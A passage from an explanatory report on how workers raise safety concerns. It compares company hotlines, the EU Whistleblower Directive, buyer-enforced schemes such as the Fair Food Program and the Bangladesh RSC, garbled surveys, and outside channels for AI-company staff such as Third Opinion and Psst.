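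About 90 percent of companies responded within the two weeks Soltes allowed. He concludes that people exaggerate when they say companies set up hotlines for show and ignore the complaints. But the advice was inconsistent. Of the 46 companies that gave a definite answer about the car park without asking for more information, about half said yes and half said no.

The test could not show what companies do about a real hazard. None of the four concerns was about physical safety. Soltes asked for guidance instead of alleging that something had already happened, partly because his university's lawyers worried about liability for false reports. He did not continue the conversation when a company asked for details. Answering a question takes a company little effort, but taking a forklift out of service might delay a shipment. He also left out smaller companies, which probably have fewer people to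 deal with complaints.

### More reports, fewer lawsuits

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) found that companies with more hotline reports had fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and the amounts were smaller. They studied nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies, which they obtained from a hotline provider. The findings are evidence against the assumption, made by executives who want zero reports, that a busy hotline means a badly run company.

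The researchers' 2018 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, gives figures for an earlier version of the study, which covered just over 900 companies. It compares companies one standard deviation apart in how actively they used their hotlines, a common yardstick for a sizeable difference.

| Period after the reports | Pending lawsuits | Total settlements |
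|---|---|---|
| Next year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Next three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

Stubben and Welch suggest that managers learn about problems through the hotline early enough to deal with them. They point out that if reports only reflected how much was going wrong, companies with more reports should have had more lawsuits too. This is a good answer to the executives, but it doesn't rule out that well-run companies both promote their hotlines and get sued less, with neither causing the other. That is quite likely, since Stubben and Welch also found that companies with weaker corporate governance used their hotlines less.

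In a press release, NAVEX Global (2018) promoted the findings as independent research showing a "clear association" between hotline use and business performance. The association is real, but a vendor benefits if customers read it as a return on their investment. Lawsuits also measure harm to the company, so a worker with bad lungs who never sues does not appear in the data.

### Whether outsiders inspire more trust

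There is little evidence that workers would rather talk to a vendor than to their own human resources department, though the preference seems natural. Soltes cites a 1999 paper in which the business ethicist Linda Treviño and colleagues concluded that companies do better to keep both reporting and investigation in-house. He notes that nearly every company in his sample had outsourced reporting. He also quotes a lawyer for whistleblowers who praised vendors' impartiality by comparing a call to one with "calling in a car insurance claim". Staff at eleven of the hotlines Soltes called told him that he had reached an outside vendor but would not say which one, which is unlikely to reassure someone about to accuse a manager.

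A hotline vendor works for the company that can fire the caller. NASA did not work for the airlines, so the success of its reporting scheme for pilots is weak evidence that company hotlines succeed.

A company's response to a report may matter more than who takes the call. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment on companies that punish misconduct mildly and hesitantly, which the paper describes as the usual case. According to the paper, a reporting system at such a company may do harm, for example by making the company look law-abiding while misconduct continues.

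### Europe requires an answer

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, requires private companies with 50 or more workers to have an internal reporting channel. A company can run the channel itself or have a third party run it. Possible third parties listed in the preamble include platform vendors, outside lawyers, auditors and trade union representatives. These third parties must offer suitable guarantees of independence, confidentiality, data protection and secrecy.

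An outside operator has to meet the same requirements as the company would:

- It must keep the identity of the reporter, and of anyone else the report mentions, from staff without authorisation to see it.
- The reporter must get an acknowledgement within seven days.
- An impartial person or department must follow up diligently and stay in touch with the reporter.
- Within three months of the acknowledgement, the reporter must hear what action the company has taken or plans to take, and why.
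- The company must explain how to report to the authorities instead.

Sarbanes-Oxley guarantees anonymity for accounting complaints but sets no deadline for a reply. The Directive guarantees a reply but lets each member state decide whether companies must accept anonymous reports. If an employer later identifies someone who reported anonymously, the Directive still protects that person from retaliation, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe the report was true.

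The Directive covers breaches of EU law in listed fields such as product safety, transport safety and nuclear safety. The list does not name workplace safety, though countries can add it. An engineer who reports a defective train brake is therefore better protected than a warehouse worker who reports a defective forklift brake, unless the worker's country has extended the law to workplace safety.

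### How often investigators confirm reports

NAVEX's latest figures cover 4,052 organisations with about 77 million employees. At the median organisation, 55 percent of reports in 2025 were anonymous. The median substantiation rate, the share of investigated reports found to be at least partly true, was 34 percent for anonymous reports and 50 percent for named ones.

Safecall (2026), a British vendor, reports a similar share of anonymous cases, 56 percent. In *Increased Anonymous Reporting is a Signal Compliance Leaders Cannot Ignore* (2026), Gregory Keating, a lawyer at the employment law firm Littler, calls the rise in anonymous reporting dangerous and blames fear of retaliation and of losing jobs to AI. He cites a third vendor, Ethico, which found a 5 percent drop in the number of reporters who identified themselves. But NAVEX's rate has stayed between 54 and 56 percent since 2022, so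 the largest data set shows little sign of a surge.

All three vendors sell hotlines. NAVEX benefits if companies believe that a rising number of reports is healthy and that anonymous reports are worth paying for. Its data cover only organisations that use its systems, and those organisations decide which reports were true. To its credit, NAVEX also publishes numbers that make its customers look bad, including that they confirmed only 16 percent of complaints about retaliation.

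### Why anonymous reports fail more often

The 16-point gap between named and anonymous reports has two common explanations. People who won't sign their names may have weaker evidence or a grudge, since they risk less by making a false accusation. Or their reports may be just as sound but harder to investigate, because the company cannot meet the reporter to go through the details. Keating takes the second view and recommends letting anonymous reporters meet an independent investigator.

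The way NAVEX calculates its rate complicates both explanations. It leaves out cases that companies closed for lack of information, which are the clearest examples of reports nobody could follow up. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company receives 100 anonymous and 100 named reports, and closes 20 of the anonymous ones and 5 of the named ones for lack of information. At NAVEX's rates, it would confirm about 27 of the remaining 80 anonymous reports and 48 of the 95 named ones. As a share of all reports received, the gap would be about 20 percentage points instead of 16. The published gap may therefore understate how much more often anonymous reports go unconfirmed. It also cannot be due only to reports that were too vague to investigate, unless companies label many of those unsubstantiated.

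The subjects of the reports, rather than anonymity, probably explain part of the gap. People stay anonymous more often when they complain about some subjects than about others, and those complaints can be harder to prove. These figures pool all the reports in NAVEX's data, so they give more weight than the medians do to large companies, where people report anonymously less often.

| Subject of report, 2025 | Anonymous | Found true |
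|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 7% | 83% |
| Data privacy | 8% | 74% |
| Health and safety | 30% | 64% |
| Harassment | 41% | 45% |
| Discrimination | 40% | 32% |
| Retaliation | 31% | 16% |

An investigator can inspect a forklift's brakes without knowing who complained about them, but needs to know who an employee is and what her manager said to decide whether she was passed over because of her religion. This difference is encouraging for anonymous safety reports, which companies confirm nearly two-thirds of the time. The low confirmation rate for retaliation reports is consistent with it, since they require proof of motive, but in retaliation cases the company is also judging whether it broke the law.

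The way workers send their reports matters too. At the median organisation, 71 percent of web reports were anonymous, compared with 50 percent of telephone reports, yet companies confirmed 39 percent of web reports and 33 percent of telephone reports. This suggests that anonymity was not the main reason reports went unconfirmed. Web reports may have done better partly because people filling in a form can choose their own words and take their time, without the trouble Soltes had with operators.

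Substantiation also depends on whom managers believe. In *Not just hearsay and rumor*, Stubben, Burris and colleagues analysed more than two million hotline reports and found that managers were more likely to believe and act on secondhand reports than firsthand ones. Most people would expect the reverse. If managers' instincts are that unpredictable, their feelings about unsigned complaints could explain some of the gap in substantiation between anonymous and named reports.

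The second explanation, that anonymous reports are harder to follow up, seems more persuasive for complaints about people's behaviour than for reports of hazards. The published averages can't show whether it is correct. The share of anonymous reporters who returned to the system rose by five percentage points in 2025, while the substantiation rate for anonymous reports hardly changed. A better test would compare anonymous reports on the same subject at the same company, separating reporters who answered questions from those who never came back.

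Anonymous reports are worth accepting even if only 34 percent are confirmed. If 55 of every 100 reports are anonymous, NAVEX's rates imply about 19 confirmed anonymous reports and 22 or 23 confirmed named ones. This estimate is rough because it combines medians, but it suggests that a company that refused anonymous reports could lose nearly half of the true ones. Some of those workers would give their names instead, while others would say nothing or go to a regulator.

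### Telling the company first

The best argument for reporting inside the company first is speed. The European Union (2019) reasons in the Directive's preamble that information should quickly reach the people closest to the problem, who are best able to investigate and fix it. A warehouse manager can take the keys out of a forklift within minutes, while OSHA may give an employer five working days just to reply. Most hazards also aren't crimes, and a company may be less defensive when it hears about them from its own staff than from an inspector.

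The objection to internal reporting is that it warns management early. If the supervisor has been signing off brake checks that nobody did, a hotline report gives him time to alter the paperwork before an inspector asks for it. The Directive allows for this risk. Countries are to encourage internal reporting only where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the worker sees no risk of retaliation, and workers may go straight to the authorities. The preamble says an authority may be better placed to act if the person ultimately responsible is involved, if someone might conceal or destroy evidence, or if the danger is urgent.

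This matters more when the company wants the problem to exist. Nobody at the warehouse gains from bad brakes as such, so a worker should want to warn the company early. When the problem comes from deliberate cost-cutting, the people who receive the report may already know about the cuts and have approved them. Outsourcing the hotline does not help much in that case. The vendor's record could later prove what the company knew and when, but neither Sarbanes-Oxley nor the Directive requires the vendor to alert a regulator.

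An internal report can also expose a worker who later goes to the authorities. If an inspector asks about a forklift she reported through the hotline, the company may still have her anonymous, PIN-protected conversation on the vendor's system, and her own words could help identify her.

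## Farms and factories from 2011: complaint channels that can penalise the employer

A company hotline sends a worker's report to her employer, which can ignore it with few consequences until someone gets hurt. On some American farms and in garment factories in Bangladesh, workers can complain to an outside body that can cause the employer to lose customers. Supermarkets, restaurant chains and clothing brands have signed contracts promising to stop buying from a farm or factory that refuses to correct a violation.

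These schemes rely less on secrecy than NASA or CIRAS does. They can penalise an employer for ignoring a complaint, which raises *p*, the chance of a fix, and for punishing the person who complained, which lowers *r*, the chance of retaliation.

### Where complaints are missing

In 2005 David Weil and Amanda Pyles studied whether American workers complain most where conditions are worst, which would let a regulator simply follow the complaints. *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies*, an article on wage and safety law, found that complaint rates varied widely between industries and that employers' compliance with the law explained little of this. The finding matters most for pay, because complaints led to 78 percent of federal wage inspections in 2004, a figure that Grittner and Johnson take from Weil and Pyles.

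Weil and Pyles wrote that workers may stay silent because they fear for their jobs, do not know their rights, doubt that they could see a complaint through, or expect nothing to come of it. All of these probably affect people in the worst jobs most. A farmworker on an H-2A visa, for example, cannot switch to another American employer. Many start work in debt because recruiters charged them illegal fees, according to the Fair Food Standards Council's *2024 State of the Program Report* (2025), and the farm can decline to have them back next season. The loss from retaliation, *L*, is very large for such a worker.

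Weil argued elsewhere that workers need an agent that can act for the whole group and reduce the risk of reprisals. A union can do both, but workers without one need some other agent. In retail and food service, Weil and colleagues found that unionisation was associated with an eightfold increase in the rate of complaints to the government.

### Tomato buyers sign contracts

The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organisation in Florida, began in the early 1990s. It helped prosecutors jail more than a dozen labour contractors for holding workers by force, but new forced labour operations kept appearing. In 2001 it turned to the companies that bought the tomatoes. Fourteen large buyers have since signed legally binding agreements with it. The buyers pay a premium that goes into workers' wages, give preference to growers that follow a code of conduct, and stop buying from any grower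 the scheme suspends.

Growers began joining the Fair Food Program in 2010. In 2011 the program expanded across Florida's tomato industry, and the Fair Food Standards Council, a separate monitoring body, took charge of inspections and complaints. By 2025 the program covered more than 20,000 workers and over 50 farms in 23 states.

Suppose a picker worries about a supervisor who drives a field truck too fast between rows of workers. She can call the council at any hour, using the number on her payslip, and speak directly to an investigator. If she complains to the farm instead, the farm must tell the council within two days.

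The council can interview managers and coworkers and examine the farm's records. If it confirms a violation, the grower must agree to a remedy that satisfies the council, which may include retraining, discipline for the supervisor, back pay or a public apology to the crew. The council does not publish the manual containing its detailed correction procedures, so outsiders cannot check what deadlines it sets. A grower that disputes a finding can appeal to arbitration.

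A grower that fails to carry out an agreed remedy may first go on probation. If it still does nothing, the council suspends it. The first suspension lasts 90 days, the second 180 days and any later one a year, or longer if the grower has not fixed the problem by then. Suspensions normally run between October 15 and June 15, so a Florida grower cannot serve one while its fields are idle. Forced labour or the systematic use of illegal child labour leads to immediate suspension.

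The code treats firing a worker for complaining, or threatening to fire them, as a serious violation in its own right. The grower must take specified steps to correct it or face suspension. A worker relying on Section 11(c) has to wait for the government to sue, but the council can threaten the farm's sales during the same harvest.

### Thirteen seasons of complaints

The council received about 4,160 complaints between November 2011 and September 2024, according to its figures on outcomes. (It gives totals of 3,919 and 4,302 elsewhere in the same report.)

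| Outcome | Complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Violation confirmed, remedy agreed | 1,334 | 32% |
| No violation confirmed, remedy agreed anyway | 1,312 | 32% |
| Not valid, or from a worker the code does not cover | 628 | 15% |
| Employer outside the scheme, information only, or no investigation possible | 886 | 21% |

Counting only the first three rows, the substantiation rate is about 41 percent. That is between NAVEX's median rates for anonymous and named hotline reports, though here an outside body judges the complaint instead of the employer. More unusually, in nearly a third of cases (the second row), the grower agreed to change something although the council had not confirmed a violation. The council attributes this to good working relationships. Some growers may also prefer a small concession to an argument with a body that can suspend them, but the worker gets a remedy either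 way.

The council resolved 54 percent of cases within two weeks, while 27 percent took four weeks or more. Speed matters on farms because pickers move on with the harvest, and the council had to abandon some investigations after losing touch with the worker. The share of cases resolved within two weeks fell from 73 percent in the 2013–14 season to 44 percent ten years later. The council says that recent complaints are less urgent and that voluntary remedies take longer to negotiate. The slowdown began by 2018–19, well before the scheme expanded rapidly in 2024, so new farms cannot be the main cause.

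Some retaliation still occurs. The council's tables list 55 findings that someone fired or threatened to fire a worker for using the code, most of them in the early seasons, and 53 findings of milder retaliation, including seven in a recent season. After four seasons in the scheme, 91 percent of farms had no further findings. On the rest, the council traced the problem to one or two supervisors and found that no worker had lost a job. These figures cover only the retaliation that the council discovered, but its investigators also interview at least half the workers present at each audit, so they would probably notice if retaliation were common.

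A tomato farm in Newport, Tennessee, shows how employers outside the Fair Food Program could respond to complaints. According to the council, the farm's former owners reacted to complaints to the Department of Labor by bursting into workers' housing with guns and forcing workers onto a bus to Mexico. Fourteen Mexican guest workers sued over abuse and retaliation, and the case settled for $390,000. In 2021 the first grower to have joined the program bought the farm and enrolled it. The council says conditions there are now much better, but the change of owner may explain as much of the improvement as the program does.

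Few of the confirmed violations concerned immediate physical danger. The tables list 36 for unsafe driving, 13 for exposure to pesticides and nine for exposure to lightning. Other complaints were about pay, verbal abuse, dirty toilets or how a farm had treated an injured worker. Besides handling individual complaints about driving, the council introduced new procedures for field trucks after only half the growers fully met its safe-driving standard in 2018–19. The share rose to 78 percent the following season.

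The council has suspended growers eight times and put them on probation 29 times. The first two suspensions, in 2011–12, were for refusing to engage with the correction process, according to the Coalition of Immokalee Workers' *2017 Annual Report* (2018). There have been no suspensions since 2019. Serious violations found through complaints also fell, from 120 in 2014–15 to seven in 2023–24. That fits the council's explanation that the threat of suspension is now enough, although the council could also have become reluctant to use its main penalty. The council supplied all these figures, and it has an interest in showing that its scheme works.

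### Bangladesh after Rana Plaza

The Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, many of them garment workers. Survivors said they had seen cracks but were afraid of losing their jobs if they reported them. Clothing brands and unions responded with the Bangladesh Accord, a legally binding agreement on factory safety with its own inspectors and complaints office. In June 2020 a new body, the RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council, or RSC, took over the Accord's operations in Bangladesh. The Accord became international and runs a similar complaints mechanism in Pakistan.

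The RMG Sustainability Council's *Standard Operating Procedure for the RSC Occupational Safety and Health Complaints Mechanism* (2024) lets any worker at a factory the RSC covers complain, or choose a person or organisation to do it for them. RSC staff can also act on press reports. The mechanism covers fire, electrical, structural and boiler safety, as well as violence, sexual harassment, excessive hours, and sick and maternity leave. The telephone line is open 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., Sunday to Thursday, when many workers are presumably in the factory.

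If a worker reports a dangerous boiler, the case goes through these steps:

1. A complaint specialist contacts the worker for details and evidence, much as NASA's analysts do in a callback.
2. The specialist or a technical expert visits the factory without warning, tours the site and checks its documents.
3. The RSC sends its findings to the factory, the brands that buy from it and the relevant union, with a remedy and a deadline.
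4. If the factory agrees, the RSC checks the repair before closing the case. Its technical staff may hand a problem that is already part of the factory's repair plan to the department that supervises such repairs.
5. If the factory disputes the finding, the RSC investigates further or holds a hearing, and can then impose a binding decision.

A factory that refuses to cooperate or to make the repair faces three stages of warnings. After that, the participating brands must stop doing business with it, and the industry's trade associations withhold documents it needs to export.

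Workers can ask the RSC to keep their names confidential, and the summaries it publishes when a case closes do not identify the complainant. The RSC treats managers as refusing to cooperate if they press an investigator for confidential information or tell an investigator, "We are paying your salary."

The procedure can expose a complainant's identity in two ways. At a hearing, the factory's managers meet the complainant unless a representative goes instead. The RSC also forwards complaints outside its remit, such as those about ordinary overtime pay, to the factory, brands and unions without investigating them. A worker who misunderstands the remit may therefore give the factory clues to who complained without getting an inspection.

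Workers filed 1,217 safety complaints in the RSC's first three years, or about 400 a year, according to the RMG Sustainability Council's *Occupational Safety and Health Complaints Mechanism* (2023). Neither the Accord nor the RSC seems to publish overall resolution times or a count of confirmed retaliation, which makes this mechanism harder to judge than the Fair Food Program. The written rules on retaliation are good. The RSC investigates reprisals as a safety matter. It excludes most pay disputes but will pursue wages that a worker lost through a reprisal, which reduces *L* as well as *r*.

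### Los Angeles County recruits community groups

Public agencies can also use outside groups to reach workers who would not call an inspector. In 2020, COVID-19 was spreading through factories and warehouses in Los Angeles County. LAist's *COVID Crackdowns at Work Have Saved Black and Latino Lives* reported that the state's workplace safety agency could not keep up with complaints and that the county's 346 health investigators could not watch every employer.

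In November the county approved public health councils, groups of workers who would learn the pandemic rules, look for violations at their own workplaces, and correct or report them. The county focused on clothing and food factories, warehouses, restaurants and grocery shops. Community organisations, including centres for garment and warehouse workers, trained the councils and helped them deal with the health department. An accompanying ordinance banned retaliation.

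This design does little to hide workers' identities. *Workers as Health Monitors*, a report on the proposal, describes councils that would meet with management to plan compliance and also report to the health department. Their members depended on the ordinance and on acting as a group for protection. A council does address the problem of a lone complainant taking all the risk.

Liberty Hill, which ran the work for the county through community groups, counted 60 councils that had reached more than 12,900 employees. The councils had submitted nearly 40 formal complaints, fewer than one each. The number may be low because managers fixed most problems once a council raised them. The Los Angeles Alliance for a New Economy, quoted by the Los Angeles County Department of Public Health, said the programme had helped it resolve issues "diplomatically and effectively". But workers may also still have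 been afraid to complain, and the totals don't show which explanation is right.

### A "yes" that proves nothing

When a complaint prompts an inspection, as with OSHA's visit to Hoy Shoe, the employer learns that someone complained, even if the name stays secret. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) analyses this problem mathematically. In its model, a manager threatens to punish a worker if head office intervenes. The more reliably head office acts on reports, the more the manager can infer from an intervention about what the worker said, and the better the threat works. If head office always acts, the worker may not report at all.

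Their solution is to garble the information, so that an intervention no longer proves that anyone complained. In a survey, a computer can do this by recording every "yes" as "yes" but changing some "no" answers to "yes" at random. If a worker's recorded "yes" leaks, she can say that she answered "no" and the computer changed it, and nobody can tell from the record whether that is true.

Garbling hides individual answers but not the total. Let *s* be the share of workers who really answered "yes", π the chance that the computer changes a "no", and *R* the share of answers recorded as "yes". The recorded share consists of the real "yes" answers plus the altered ones:

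*R* = *s* + π(1 − *s*)

Solving for *s* gives the correction formula:

*s* = (*R* − π) / (1 − π)

Suppose 1,000 workers answer a question about their supervisor. Fifty say "yes" and 950 say "no", and the computer changes 20 percent of the "no" answers, or 190, to "yes". The record now has 240 "yes" answers, or 24 percent. The formula gives (0.24 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.05, so the firm learns that 5 percent of its workers have a complaint. Of the 240 workers with a recorded "yes", only 50, about 21 percent, actually answered "yes". An employer could punish all 240, like the company in the earlier court case that fired all three workers it suspected, but it would punish nearly four workers who had not complained for every one who had.

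If the computer decides separately for each worker whether to change a "no" to a "yes", the number of altered answers varies by chance, and the estimate of 5 percent would typically be off by about 1.5 percentage points. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, reduce this error by fixing the number of workers whose "no" will become "yes". In the example above, choosing exactly 200 of the 1,000 workers in advance would cut the typical error to about 0.3 points.

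In practice they chose two in every ten. This slightly reduces workers' protection, because if three of the ten have a recorded "yes", at least one of them must have meant it.

In an older technique, the person answering does the randomising, for example by rolling a die in private to decide which question to answer. People often ignore the instructions and give the safest answer. Having a computer alter the answers avoids this, but workers have to trust that the computer does what the interviewer says.

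### The trial in a garment firm

Boudreau and colleagues tested the method with one of Bangladesh's largest clothing manufacturers, whose senior managers suspected they knew of only a small part of the mistreatment in their factories. Interviewers from a university institute phoned 2,245 workers from two plants outside working hours and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to direct questions or to garbling with π at 20 percent.

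The results below are from Boudreau and colleagues (2024), with 95 percent ranges calculated from their standard errors.

| Harassment by supervisor | Reported under direct questions | Increase with garbling | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 0.5 to 8.6 |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 0.8 to 7.9 |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 1.1 to 8.4 |

Reports of physical harassment nearly quadrupled. The ranges are wide, but none includes zero, so garbling very probably brought out reports that direct questions missed. Some of the increase may have come from how interviewers introduced the system rather than from the garbling itself. They told workers in the garbled group that the system made it safe to report and that their answers were "fully protected". The script for direct questions did not say this, though the researchers promised everyone confidentiality.

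The trial also tested a form of de-identification, in which interviewers didn't ask some workers about their production team and supervisor. This had no clear effect on reporting, perhaps because the interviewers still called the workers' own phones. Spending extra time on friendly conversation had no clear overall effect either, though it may have helped women report sexual harassment and made men less willing to report it, possibly because all the interviewers were women.

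VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), the researchers' own summary, estimates that at least one worker reported sexual harassment in 40 percent of production teams, and that a second worker did so in only 8 percent of those teams. A system that acts only after two matching complaints would therefore miss most cases.

A garbled "yes" is too weak to justify firing a supervisor, since most of the recorded complaints may be false. The researchers suggest milder responses, such as training or a closer annual review. The method may suit physical hazards better, because an inspection does little harm to a factory with a sound boiler. An intermediary could inspect every site with a recorded "yes" and act on what it finds. But a yes-or-no answer gives an inspector few details, and someone has to think of the right question beforehand.

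Routine inspections can also give workers some anonymity. When the Fair Food Standards Council audits a farm and interviews half the workers, the grower cannot easily tell who mentioned a problem or whether the council already knew about it from a complaint.

In the long run, supervisors might respond to garbling with harsher threats, and workers might falsely accuse a supervisor they dislike. Boudreau and colleagues warn that either would make it hard to interpret a rise or fall in reports. Chassang and Padró i Miquel advise organisations to start with mild responses, wait until people are willing to complain, and then increase enforcement without making individual reports more revealing. The trial tested only the first part of this advice, because it measured what workers reported and not how the company responded.

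### Monitors with their own aims

Employers have some reason to doubt that these bodies are neutral. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers spent years campaigning against conditions on growers' farms before its code applied there. In Los Angeles, Liberty Hill said that organising around the health councils could help workers improve their conditions "for the long haul", an aim well beyond COVID-19. *Employers Beware* (2020), a warning to businesses, said the $5 million programme "essentially deputizes" employees. A group that wants new members might favour complaints that help it recruit them.

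The Fair Food Program's results show little sign of this. Its monitor has turned down hundreds of complaints, and growers help to review the rules. Growers have appealed to arbitration only once, which the monitor takes as evidence of fairness. That is weak evidence, because a grower may have to pay the costs if it loses and will need the monitor's approval again next season. The right to appeal is still a safeguard that workers' campaigns do not usually offer the companies they criticise.

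Sympathy with workers may also help make such a body useful. Unions openly side with workers, and their members complain more. The RSC's problem is closer to a lack of sympathy. The RMG Sustainability Council's *Monthly Report March 2025* (2025) describes the council's approach as "customer-centric" and promises to empower "all our customers", which is odd language for a body meant to protect workers from their employers.

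### Dependence on the buyers

Companies choose whether to sign these schemes' contracts, but the contracts are binding once signed. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers has persuaded 14 buyers to sign in more than 20 years of campaigning. A suspended grower loses only its sales to those 14 and can still sell to everyone else. Brands also fund the Accord, according to Global Deal's *Achieving effective human rights due diligence in the garment and textile industry*, and could weaken it by leaving.

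Workers whose employers do not supply these companies get little help. About 360 of the complaints to the Fair Food Standards Council involved employers outside the scheme and ended without a resolution. When a factory has no participating brand, the RSC gives its workers the number of a government helpline, and contacts the government itself only about emergencies such as accidents or child labour. The garment workers with the weakest protection may well be in factories that supply no well-known brand.

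In 2024 the US Department of Agriculture awarded more than $15 million to farms in the Fair Food Program, and more than two dozen farms joined in response to the department's incentives. If some of these new farms sell little to the participating buyers, the threat of suspension will matter less to them than it did to Florida's tomato growers, especially after the grants run out.

Suspending an employer can also hurt the workers the system is meant to protect. Pickers may lose work if a farm loses its main buyers in the middle of a harvest, and a factory that loses its brands may close. Supervisors can discourage complaints by pointing to this risk, without threatening anyone in particular. The steps before suspension reduce the risk, because an employer can keep its customers by fixing the problem. But workers whose employer seems likely to refuse still have a reason not to complain, because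 the penalty that makes the intermediary effective could also put them out of work.

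## AI companies from 2024: outside help for staff with safety concerns

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, quit in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He gave up equity so that he could criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public in May 2024.

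An employer can usually do little to a worker who has left, but these agreements made *L*, the loss from retaliation, very large even for former employees. Current employees had a different problem during the inquiry into Sam Altman's conduct, which took place after OpenAI's board briefly removed him as chief executive in November 2023. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that employees had no way to give the investigators information confidentially.

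### The Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- The company will not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding pay that someone has already earned.
- It will set up a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
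- It will let staff raise concerns openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

Eleven of the 13 signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI. All four who still worked there withheld their names.

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them, because those laws focus on illegal acts and many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. Unlike a pilot who descends too early, a company that tests a model too hastily may not have broken any rule that a worried engineer could point to.

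Under the second and fourth principles, staff would use an adequate anonymous process before going public, but would keep the right to speak publicly until one exists. This gives a company that dislikes leaks a reason to create one. But the letter does not define "adequate", so a company and a worker could easily disagree about whether the worker had to use the process first. The process must also be "verifiably" anonymous, a higher standard than most company hotlines meet, because a caller has to trust the vendor to leave her name out of the report and cannot check that it did.

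### A hotline for half-formed worries

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposed a less formal channel, a safety hotline that AI company staff could call to talk through a concern. He thought a formal process would deter people whose worries were still half-formed. A formal report needs an allegation, and someone who has seen a single odd test result may not be ready to make one. They may also doubt their own judgement, since few people have worked on similar systems and there is little precedent for what is normal.

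If an employee is only 30 percent sure that a problem is real, the expected benefit of reporting it is only 30 percent of what it would be if she were certain. The risk to her job does not shrink in the same way, because an employer may punish a mistaken report as readily as a correct one. Talking to someone knowledgeable could settle whether the problem is real before she takes that risk.

*How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI* (Frazier, January 2026) proposed a hotline for state attorneys general. Frazier worried that hasty laws could block good uses of AI, while slow ones could leave consumers exposed to fraud and abuse. The hotline would serve a different purpose from an informal chat, because attorneys general enforce the law. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An employee who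 only wants to know whether her worry makes sense might hesitate to call an office that could sue her employer.

### Third Opinion relays a question

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, runs a service that comes close to Frazier's first idea, though it works mostly in writing. AIWI's *Third Opinion* lets people who work on advanced AI put a question to outside experts without giving away confidential information. It works like this:

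1. The worker writes a question that leaves out confidential facts and anything that could identify her or her company. She submits it through Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from.
2. The site gives her login details. AIWI stores no email address, so it cannot notify her of a reply and she has to keep checking.
3. AIWI arranges a call on anonymous calling software, with her camera off and no real name. They sharpen the question together and discuss which experts to ask.
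4. AIWI approaches the experts. They see the question only after agreeing to keep it confidential.
5. AIWI passes on their answers and relays any further questions. This can take several weeks.
6. The worker can stop there, or AIWI can introduce her to a support organisation where legal privilege covers what she says. It deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

AIWI gives the example of Tom, who works at an imaginary company that doesn't publish its safety test results. Tom first asks, "Should my lab publish their model evals?", which an expert would struggle to answer usefully. After the call, the question becomes which factors should decide whether a company publishes its tests, when it would be right not to, and what other leading companies have done. Tom never has to describe his employer, and he can compare the answers with what he knows about it.

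This suits questions that could arise at many companies. Anita Godsey could have asked a toxicologist whether people spraying a certain chemical need masks without mentioning Hoy Shoe. It works less well for a discovery that only one company has made. If a model has done something new and alarming in training, an expert could identify the company from a precise question about it, while a vague question would get a vague answer. AIWI advises people to consider whether a knowledgeable colleague who read the question could work out its source. For some of the most serious concerns, a colleague may be able to.

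Choosing experts is similarly difficult, because AIWI looks for people with no meaningful involvement in the worker's company but asks only what type of organisation she works for. To be safe, it might have to exclude everyone with ties to any leading AI company, including many of the people best able to judge the question. Workers can suggest experts and refuse to let anyone they don't know see the question. AIWI does not promise that it will find an expert or that the answer will be right.

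It also says that complete security is impossible and that many of the risks are on the worker's side. It tells people not to use a work computer, to connect from a public network they don't normally use, and to have an AI model running on their own machine rewrite the question to disguise their writing style. A court could in principle order AIWI to hand over a conversation it had not yet deleted, which is another reason to leave out confidential facts.

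Third Opinion sends nothing to the worker's employer or to a regulator, so it cannot fix a hazard itself. It may lead to a better report, or keep someone from risking a career over a misunderstanding. AIWI says most people seek support "(far) too late". If a worker still wants to act after hearing from the experts, AIWI helps them find lawyers and money for legal costs and, where the law allows, introduces the experts to the lawyers.

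### Psst stores accounts until they match

Psst, another nonprofit, lets workers who are sure about what they saw but don't want to be the first to report it leave an account in a "digital safe" and wait for a colleague to do the same. It began accepting submissions from government and technology workers on January 20, 2025, according to Columbia Journalism Review (2025). By August 2025 it had five employees and a network of lawyers who worked for free or for a share of any award, according to Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*.

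The safe is an information escrow. In ordinary escrow, a third party holds money until both sides of a sale keep their promises. In an information escrow, the third party holds reports until enough of them match, then releases them together, so no one has to take the risk of complaining alone. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab designed new software for the safe. Its paper, *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst*, says the aim is to avoid exposing any one whistleblower too early.

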